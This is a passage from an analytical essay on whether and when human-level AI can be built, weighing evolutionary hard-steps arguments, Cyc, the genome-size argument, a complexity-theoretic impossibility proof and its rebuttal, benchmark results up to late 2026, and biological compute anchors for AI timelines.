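In Carter's model, hard steps take longer on average than the time available, but the model doesn't specify how much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate this from the dates of the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They started by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition takes on average. They allowed anything from about the time a bacterium needs to divide to 10^19 years, and treated each tenfold range as equally likely.

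They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition succeeded. In one version with three transitions (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), they began with a 27% probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all three in time. The update reduced this to 0.2% and left them about 94% sure that the chance is below one in a trillion.

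This startling result comes mostly from the starting assumptions. The dates rule out very fast transitions but, like the table above, provide almost no evidence about how slow the slow ones are. The conclusion that they are probably slower by many orders of magnitude comes from allowing waits of up to 10^19 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any such upper limit will be controversial. They calculated that, in a three-transition model, one would have to exclude average waits of more than about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence has more than a 10% chance of evolving. They consider such a limit unrealistically low.

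That may be so for the origin of life, since nobody knows how it happened. It is less obvious for human intelligence, which evolved from apes that were already clever. Biologists who think natural selection could turn an ape into something like a human by small, useful changes have a reason to reject a wait of 10^19 years for that transition. The calculation doesn't take that reason into account. People who accept SIA will reject the result altogether, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge.

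### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, February 2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether the model is needed at all. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. People regard these as hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer two other possible explanations for this.

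An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have also happened in lineages that died out without trace. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants and most algae took in a bacterium that became the chloroplast, the part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, though biologists had long regarded the first event as unique. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

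Alternatively, the first lineage to evolve a trait may have prevented others from evolving it, as humans may have done with intelligence. Early photosynthetic bacteria, for example, could have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals evolved working photosynthesis.

Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared so late because the planet took a long time to become suitable, particularly in its oxygen levels, and not because evolution needed luck. People can't live permanently where there is less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has been reliably above that level for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. This explanation challenges Carter's claim that it is hard to think of any reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues say they have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not disproved it.

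Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They assumed that vertebrates could not come onto land until there was enough oxygen, and that intelligence could not evolve before then. This made fast transitions more plausible, but they still found a probability of over 60% that planets like ours have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving intelligence. That figure again depends heavily on where they set the upper limit, so the result shows only that late oxygen doesn't refute the hard-steps model.

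Watson (2025) defends hard steps in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, published in August 2025. He accepts that the planet took a long time to change, but argues that unlikely biological events started the changes. The atmosphere could fill with oxygen only after bacteria had evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which as far as anyone knows happened once. He estimates a delay of about half a billion years between that event and the rise of oxygen, and more than a billion years between the origin of eukaryotes and the world of large animals.

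Including such delays lowers the estimated number of hard steps, because less time remains for steps that depend on chance. Subtracting 1.5 billion years from the 5.6 billion leaves 4.1 billion. If the average time left over is 4.1/(*n* + 1) billion years and we have 1.1 billion, *n* is about 2.7. Watson's model gives two or three. He also thinks the even spacing of the most difficult transitions supports the hard-steps model. This is weak evidence, since he and others use even spacing as a test when choosing candidate steps.

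Telescope observations may eventually help settle part of the dispute. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like today's. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres could be fairly common. But finding one would mainly be evidence about photosynthesis, which isn't needed to build AI.

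### Which difficulties would matter to an engineer?

Shulman and Bostrom's premise that intelligence is non-hard could be false for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose eukaryotes arise on one living planet in a trillion, but once a planet has animals with simple brains, human-level intelligence nearly always follows. The premise would then be false, because most planets with life would never produce intelligence. But engineers could ignore this problem, because they already have working computers and don't have to build them out of cells. The evolutionary argument works as long as evolution had no extraordinary luck with the things engineers still have to design.

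The first neurons are a harder case. Engineers can simulate a neuron, and simple models predict the behaviour of real ones quite well, but the models may leave out something subtle that large brains depend on. If so, that would be a problem for emulation and perhaps for other kinds of AI. Engineers can at least study neurons directly, since every animal with a brain has them, whereas nobody has a specimen of the first living cell.

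In his slides, Shulman sets out three main possibilities that the evidence from octopuses and crows leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems. The nervous system of our shared wormlike ancestor may have been unusually easy to extend, in which case the lucky step came early. Or there may have been a hard step between humans and animals like crows, octopuses and monkeys. The first possibility would be the best news for engineers, but they might get little warning of human-level AI, because a machine as clever as a mouse or a chimpanzee would not be far from the human level.

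The timing of evolution limits the third possibility but doesn't exclude it. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last produced human intelligence. The other six would be scattered at random over the 4.5 billion years before it, so the chance that even one of them fell in the last six million years is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there has been at most one hard step since the split. But even one could make human-level AI hard to reach, because the model sets no upper limit on how hard that step was.

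Biologists disagree about whether any such step exists. Mills and colleagues argue that most differences between humans and other animals are differences of degree, and that tool use, problem-solving, communication and learning from others all have precedents in other species. Language is the strongest candidate for an exception. Some linguists think it depends on an ability to nest phrases inside other phrases without limit, and that this ability appeared suddenly. If the ability required a particular combination of genetic changes, each useless without the others, natural selection could not have built it gradually, and it might have taken extraordinary luck. Others think language evolved step by step, as eyes did.

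Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, describe symbolic language and the genetic code as two thresholds that few forms of life ever cross. They argue that a code and its interpreter are each useless without the other, so both have to stay matched as they develop. This is a reason why language might be hard to evolve, but they present their main claim as a conjecture.

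Even if they are right, engineers may not face the same obstacle, because a machine can learn from the enormous amount people have already said and written, which the first speakers could not do. Large language models learn this way and easily handle phrases inside phrases. A rare step would matter much more if it gave humans something a machine can't pick up from our words, such as whatever lets a child learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text these models need.

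## Direct programming and machine learning as routes to human-level AI

Most AI researchers have not tried to copy a brain or rerun evolution. For several decades many tried to write intelligent programs by hand, and companies now train programs on huge amounts of text and other data. The existence of human intelligence is better evidence that human-level AI can be trained than that it can be written by hand.

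If the brain is a machine, every adult is an example of machine learning reaching human-level intelligence, since babies become intelligent by learning from their surroundings. Nobody has seen direct programming, in which people write down what a system needs to know, produce the same result. However, the example of babies doesn't show that engineers can find a suitable starting point for learning, because evolution produced the baby's brain.

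Chalmers thinks that if human-level AI is possible, it should be possible through a learning or evolutionary process. In his reply to Aleksander, he adds that such a process might take a very different route from human intelligence, so its designers wouldn't need to understand their own minds first, as they would if they programmed the AI directly.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

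When Chalmers lists the routes to human-level AI, he expresses doubt about direct programming but gives no reason. According to The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that direct human methods wouldn't produce self-improving AI and that simulated evolution was the most plausible way. The best evidence for his doubt comes from Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984.

Lenat had earlier written programs that looked for new mathematical ideas by following rules of thumb. They made promising discoveries at first but then stalled. He concluded that they lacked common sense and that people would have to supply it. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Gary Marcus calls him the first person to try really hard to make AI of this kind work.

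Cyc's programmers wrote facts and rules in a formal language, and software drew conclusions from them. Lenat (1995) gives examples. People have to be awake to eat. You can usually see someone's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Given the first rule and the fact that Fred was eating at noon, Cyc can infer that he was awake then. Lenat pointed out that even children's encyclopedias are unlikely to include such facts, because their writers assume everybody knows them.

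Rules like these have exceptions. A patient with a feeding tube can take in food while asleep. If you halve a lump of peanut butter thirty times, nobody would call what remains a lump. A programmer can add a rule for each exception, but the new rules have exceptions too.

In 1986, Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and produced about 30 million assertions. That is about as much labour as Lenat had allowed for, and about 120 times his minimum number of rules. Lenat had expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would start to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. He predicted a breakthrough several times, but it never came.

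Cyc's failure alone doesn't prove that direct programming is impossible. Cyc may have needed 300 million assertions, or a better way of reasoning with the ones it had. But nobody could tell how much more it needed, so its growth was a poor guide to when it would succeed.

Meanwhile, machine learning produced much of what Lenat wanted. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that he believed advances in machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He contrasted programs that excel at chess and Go with programs that could hold long conversations and influence decisions about human life. Large language models now hold such conversations, and people ask them about symptoms and medicines.

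Lenat was right that books seldom state common-sense facts, but these facts affect what people write. In a story, someone who saws a table in half ends up with a ruined table, not two tables. A learning algorithm that processes enough stories can pick up the pattern without anyone writing it down as a rule. Lenat's worry still has some force when people consider whether to trust the resulting system with decisions about human life.

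### Does the genome limit the size of the design?

A newborn doesn't need 30 million hand-written facts, so perhaps the starting point for an intelligent system can be quite small. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimates its size from the human genome. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record. The genome's three billion positions take six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to about 800 million.

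Kurzweil reasons that DNA is repetitive enough to compress to about 50 million bytes. If half of that describes the brain, the design takes 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, which carried an attack on Kurzweil by the biologist PZ Myers. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil concludes more modestly that the brain has a lot of complexity but not "vast complexity".

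Kurzweil's claim that the human genome can be compressed to 50 million bytes is doubtful, since programs designed for compressing DNA only get it down to about 600 million. But his figure may still be about right, because by some estimates natural selection preserves less than a tenth of the genome.

Myers and Kurzweil disagreed less than their tone suggested. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both thought you have to examine the brain itself to find out how it works. Kurzweil said he had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that the genome is only a seed that starts a process, and that many later activities and interactions keep adding information.

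Plenty of biological evidence supports Myers. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, the cell needs a body to keep it alive, and the brain needs an environment to develop in. A baby born with dense cataracts may never see well if surgeons remove them too late, because the visual parts of the brain need patterns of light to develop properly.

How much the extra information matters to engineers depends on where it comes from. Some comes from chance events particular to one person, which engineers don't need to reproduce. Much comes from experience after birth, which they could supply through training. The laws of physics and the contents of the egg also contribute, and nobody knows how long a description of the egg would have to be. Kurzweil's estimate is therefore a reasonable rough size for the inherited part of the design, but not for everything an adult brain contains.

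The genome is too small to list the brain's connections. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each one leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 450 trillion bytes in total, 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must instead provide rules for how neurons grow and connect, while experience and chance determine the rest. The genome is therefore a better argument for reaching human-level AI through machine learning than for writing it by hand in a million lines of code.

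A short design is also useless without something to carry it out. In an embryo, chemistry does this automatically, but a computer would have to simulate the chemistry. Based on the earlier figures for simulating a brain atom by atom, simulating just the last day before birth would take about 2 × 10^45 FLOP, even though a newborn's brain is only about a quarter of its adult size. That is 20,000 times Cotra's estimate for rerunning all of evolution. Engineers could avoid most of this computation by writing rules about neurons instead of molecules, but then they could no longer use the size of the genome to estimate how long the rules would be.

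A short program can still be hard to find. There are about 10^240 possible programs 100 bytes long. Modern AI has a short design that took a long time to discover. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, contains 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the code needed to train such a model can fit in a few thousand lines. Researchers had worked on neural networks for more than sixty years before anyone wrote that code.

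### A proof that learning from data is intractable

Machine learning searches for a program automatically, so people don't have to write it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no such search can produce human-like intelligence in a realistic time. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. They dispute that this makes it achievable in practice.

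Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves at least slightly like a human.

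They set the standard very low. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The program has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The last term, ε(*n*), is a small margin that depends on *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

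Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in a given situation. A random choice is right 1% of the time. If situations take *n* = 1,000 bits to describe and the program must beat chance by 1/*n*, it passes if it is right 1.1% of the time. And Dr. Ingenia's method has to produce such a program only some of the time.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. You know that either a short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning here that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

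The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some learning method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, and treat each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, none does.

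The learning method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently too, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They say building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too.

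Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap between the first and second steps. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. The puzzle can contain almost any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones from a code designed so that nobody can find the pattern. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on such examples.

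Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof's mathematics depends on the examples being human behaviour. If the proof worked, it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but they learned to do this well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that no efficient method can learn every kind of pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

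Children illustrate the same problem, since they learn to speak and behave much as other people do by observing them for a few years. If the theorem applied to human behaviour in particular, it would seem to rule this out too. Children can learn this way because their brains start with tendencies that suit the patterns they will meet, and so don't have to learn arbitrary ones. Machine learning researchers call such tendencies inductive biases, and engineers can build them into a learning system. The network that did so well on ImageNet in 2012, for example, had a structure suited to images.

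To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular pattern is intractable to learn, whatever inductive biases the learner has. Guerzhoy considers a possible shortcut, which is to argue that some human behaviour might be unlearnable because people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including a secret code. But if the examples include the intermediate steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If they leave out the key to the code, a learner's failure is little evidence about intelligence, since no person could learn the code from those examples either.

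Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning will succeed, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim that AI systems are decoys in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, and cited their earlier paper as support. But Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, so the question of whether machine learning can reach the human level depends on inductive biases, data and experiment.

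### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

In 2010, Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. The results since then look very different.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

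The hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The best system solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI introduced this part in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set.

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on small, unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

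Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject this kind of evidence. They say prominent tests are unreliable because models have seen the answers in training, the tests are badly constructed, and companies optimise their systems for high scores. They also dismiss an argument from universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any of a very wide class of mathematical functions. Those theorems are indeed weak support for a forecast, since they don't guarantee that training will find the right network or that anyone could afford to build one large enough.

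Some of their complaints about tests are well founded. OpenAI audited a popular programming test, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Most of the 138 problems it examined also had faulty checks, but these rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Leaked answers are less likely to explain the results on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize keeps its scoring games private. The gap between Astra's two scores is a better reason for caution, since it shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

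Landgrebe and Smith's deeper objection is that no model can cope with open-ended environments, and even a genuine score on a closed test wouldn't refute that. Results from real work are better evidence, and they are more mixed. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that humans had still needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

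METR's measure has a similar limitation, because it requires a success rate of only 50%. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each without help, it will complete the project about 3% of the time. A person who checks the agent's work after each task can greatly improve those odds, but is then supplying part of the intelligence.

People also disagree about whether any existing system has reached the human level. Chen, Danks and their colleagues think large language models already have (see the section on the emulation argument), while Van Rooij and colleagues think such systems don't approximate human behaviour at all. Dan Mitropolsky (2026) says on an MIT laboratory's blog that there is still no good answer to how we would know that a system had reached artificial general intelligence, a term many people use for roughly the human level.

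Chalmers's definition also leaves the question open. Astra is far better at mathematics than an average human, who could not solve a single FrontierMath problem, so a score that averaged many abilities might well put it above the human level. But the definition also covers the disposition to learn, and companies usually leave a model's internal numbers unchanged after release, much like the frozen brain described earlier. The model can keep notes and look things up, which partly makes up for this, but an employee who could learn a job only by rereading notes would be at a serious disadvantage. One can reasonably doubt that any current system fully matches an average human, but it is much harder to argue that they all fall far short.

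### Learning from what people wrote

This record supports Chalmers's conclusion more directly than either of his arguments does. In 2010, AI systems were nowhere near the human level. Sixteen years later, they match or exceed people at many kinds of intellectual work. Researchers achieved this without emulating a brain or rerunning evolution, using one of the other methods Chalmers had left open.

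The success of large language models is much weaker evidence for the evolutionary argument itself. The models learn from text, and evolved minds wrote nearly all of it. Even if intelligence rarely evolves, an intelligent species may eventually write billions of pages and train computers on them, and the training would work just as well as if intelligence were common. So the success of these models can't show whether intelligence evolves easily.

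Language models are weak evidence on whether engineers can match evolution by foresight, because they learned from the writing of humans, whom evolution had already produced. Training one is closer to brain emulation than to evolution, since engineers are copying something that already works. But they copy what people write, not the brain processes that produce it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this makes a language model more like a simulation of human behaviour than an emulation.

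A child who grew up without language or teaching would not reach an ordinary adult's level of intelligence, so learning from people is arguably no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent. But that doesn't make the two kinds of learning equally good evidence about evolution. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears in its first ten years or so. Evolution produced some way of learning from far less, and engineers have not yet shown that they can match it.

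A cleaner test would use a system that learned without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero came close in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and became stronger than any human at each by playing against itself. This shows that engineers can sometimes surpass evolved intelligence without copying what people do. But people supplied the goal and the rules, which fit on a few pages for each game. Nobody has yet trained a system to anything like human-level intelligence in a richer world without human text or examples.

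## How the arguments get from "possible" to "before long"

Human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but not how soon AI could reach it. Similarly, the existence of birds didn't show when people would build an aeroplane. Even the Wright brothers couldn't tell how close they were. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

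Fusion shows how much the wait can vary. In 1920, the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that stars shine by fusing hydrogen into helium. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb 32 years later, but after more than a century, no fusion power station sells electricity. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The Sun was the existence proof for both the bomb and the power station, but a power station, unlike a bomb, has to release energy continuously and cheaply.

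Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that we can predict that artificial general intelligence will come eventually, because human brains already solve the problem and researchers keep making progress. But he rejects the dates people attach to this argument, because he thinks people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

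### A few centuries of progress

Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, and supports this timescale mainly with the general progress of science. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (before 2040). He was more cautious than the people he cited. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021.

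In his reply to critics, Chalmers sketched a timetable for emulation. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people could simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings, which brings the date to about 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and did not claim they were science.

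The timetable is deliberately slow, so it can't be the reason he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100. He must have expected either emulation to progress much faster than the timetable or another route to reach human-level AI first.

A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives similar probabilities without using any facts about brains or evolution. If people have tried to do something for *n* years and failed every year, the chance that they succeed within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, the field had gone 54 years without reaching the human level by 2010.

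| Years after 2010 | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30/85 | 35% |
| 90 | 90/145 | 62% |
| 300 | 300/355 | 85% |

Laplace's rule is crude. It ignores how many people are working on the problem, and in 1956 it would have given them a 50% chance of success within a year. It also assumes that success is possible, so it would give absurdly high odds for perpetual motion machines, which inventors have been trying to build for centuries. Human brains are an existence proof, which is a good reason to make that assumption for AI, but the percentages come from the number of years people have been trying.

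### Computers as fast as a brain

Forecasters who wanted a date within decades usually estimated when computers would be as fast as a brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed sooner than he expected (Japan's Earth Simulator was more than three times as fast in 2002), but human-level AI did not arrive with them. By 1998, Moravec had raised his estimate to 10^14 and was expecting cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate was 10^16.

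Moravec based his figure on the retina because researchers understood its computations better than those of the rest of the brain. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations per second, then scaled that number up to the whole brain.

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He points out that Moravec assumed the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's signals need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times as much as Moravec assumed. The factor for scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons,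 synapses or energy use.

Carlsmith gave more weight to a different method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons:

1. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. A typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
3. Modelling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
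4. Deciding when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons should fire takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range again.

He thought that learning would probably fit within this range and that other kinds of signalling would add little. These are his results:

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13–10^17 |
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10^12–10^15 |
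| Neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16–10^20 |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain can do, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. His central figure is well below the 10^19 that Zanichelli and colleagues give for an emulation, partly because he requires only the same abilities, not a model of the brain's wiring. He compares the question to asking how many bricks would replace a steel bridge, where 100,000 might be enough but a better designer might manage with fewer.

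*Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses a higher estimate by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers. He thought that running a brain's algorithms would take at least 10^21 FLOP/s and that this could not be reached this century. One Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 simple operations per second, so a million of them would match his figure in theory, and AI companies already own many millions of such chips. But getting a million chips to work together as a single brain would be much harder than buying them.

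By Carlsmith's central estimate, computing speed was no longer an obstacle by 2020, when ten chips that cost about $10,000 each could together perform up to 10^15 FLOP/s. But he warned that even if his best guesses were right, AI systems as capable as the brain wouldn't necessarily arrive soon, because somebody would still have to create the software. He noted that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this problem and had further arguments about how people would solve it.

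### A lifetime of computing

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities through training, which takes far more computation than running them for a few seconds. It might therefore be fairer to compare training with all the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept": if a certain amount of computation "trained" a human brain, perhaps the same amount could train a machine. She called one version the lifetime anchor.

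A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses a somewhat wider range for the brain's speed and gives 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, and it was clearly not as intelligent as an average adult. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much computation as 500 human lifetimes. So a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods engineers have been using. That isn't surprising, since a baby's brain starts with tendencies shaped by evolution, while a language model starts with random numbers.

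Cotra had expected the simple figure to be too low. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, reports that her lifetime anchor has a median of about 10^28 FLOP and that she gave it a weight of only 5%. Her figures assume the methods of 2020, which have since improved. Grok 4's training run used about a twentieth of the median, but if each operation became three times as effective every year for five years, the run would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That would be well above the median, yet Grok 4 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which was Cotra's target. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, though half of the anchor's probability lies above the median.

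She gave most of the weight in her forecast to anchors that combine the size of a brain with estimates of how much data a network that large would need. She then estimated when someone could afford the training. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about her forecast written soon after it came out, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

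### Can a biological figure set a date?

Yudkowsky thinks that none of these calculations can produce a useful date. He compares them to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw about 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Nobody would make that prediction, because everyone knows that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they don't know the details.

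In his view, the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about building intelligent systems
- how much computing power it takes to build one, given what they know

People can plot the first and extrapolate it, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. Moravec was roughly right about available computing power but still wrong about when human-level AI would arrive.

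Yudkowsky thinks that engineers could eventually build a mind that needs less computation than a brain. Neurons can perform only a few hundred steps per second one after another, while a chip can perform billions, and he estimates that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. These comparisons show that a better design is possible, but they don't show when somebody will find it.

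Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned Cotra's report, thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood its purpose. He had already explained in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he didn't use the method to find an exact date. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's reasoning that by the time people can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody may well have got there by that route "or any cheaper route". The date is therefore a soft upper bound, and AI should arrive sooner if researchers find a better route.

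This defence works only if the expensive route would succeed. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, and that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar to such a network would probably work, given enough computing power and a few more decades of innovation. The example of the brain doesn't settle this disagreement, because brains aren't networks of that kind and don't learn in the same way.

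The systems built since then favour Karnofsky's view. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten found that larger training runs had kept producing better systems in a fairly predictable way, and that no new method of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind had replaced deep learning. It attributes most of the error in Cotra's date to her assumption that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

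A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the growth rate of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how well algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much as GPT-3 used in 2020, training runs would reach that level in about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one. But if the estimate of how much computation a brain does is ten times too low, the date is later by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster one.

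In this kind of model, the predicted date doesn't change very much even if the brain is a poor guide to the amount of computation needed. The growth rate has a much larger effect, and it comes from the AI industry's records, not from biology.

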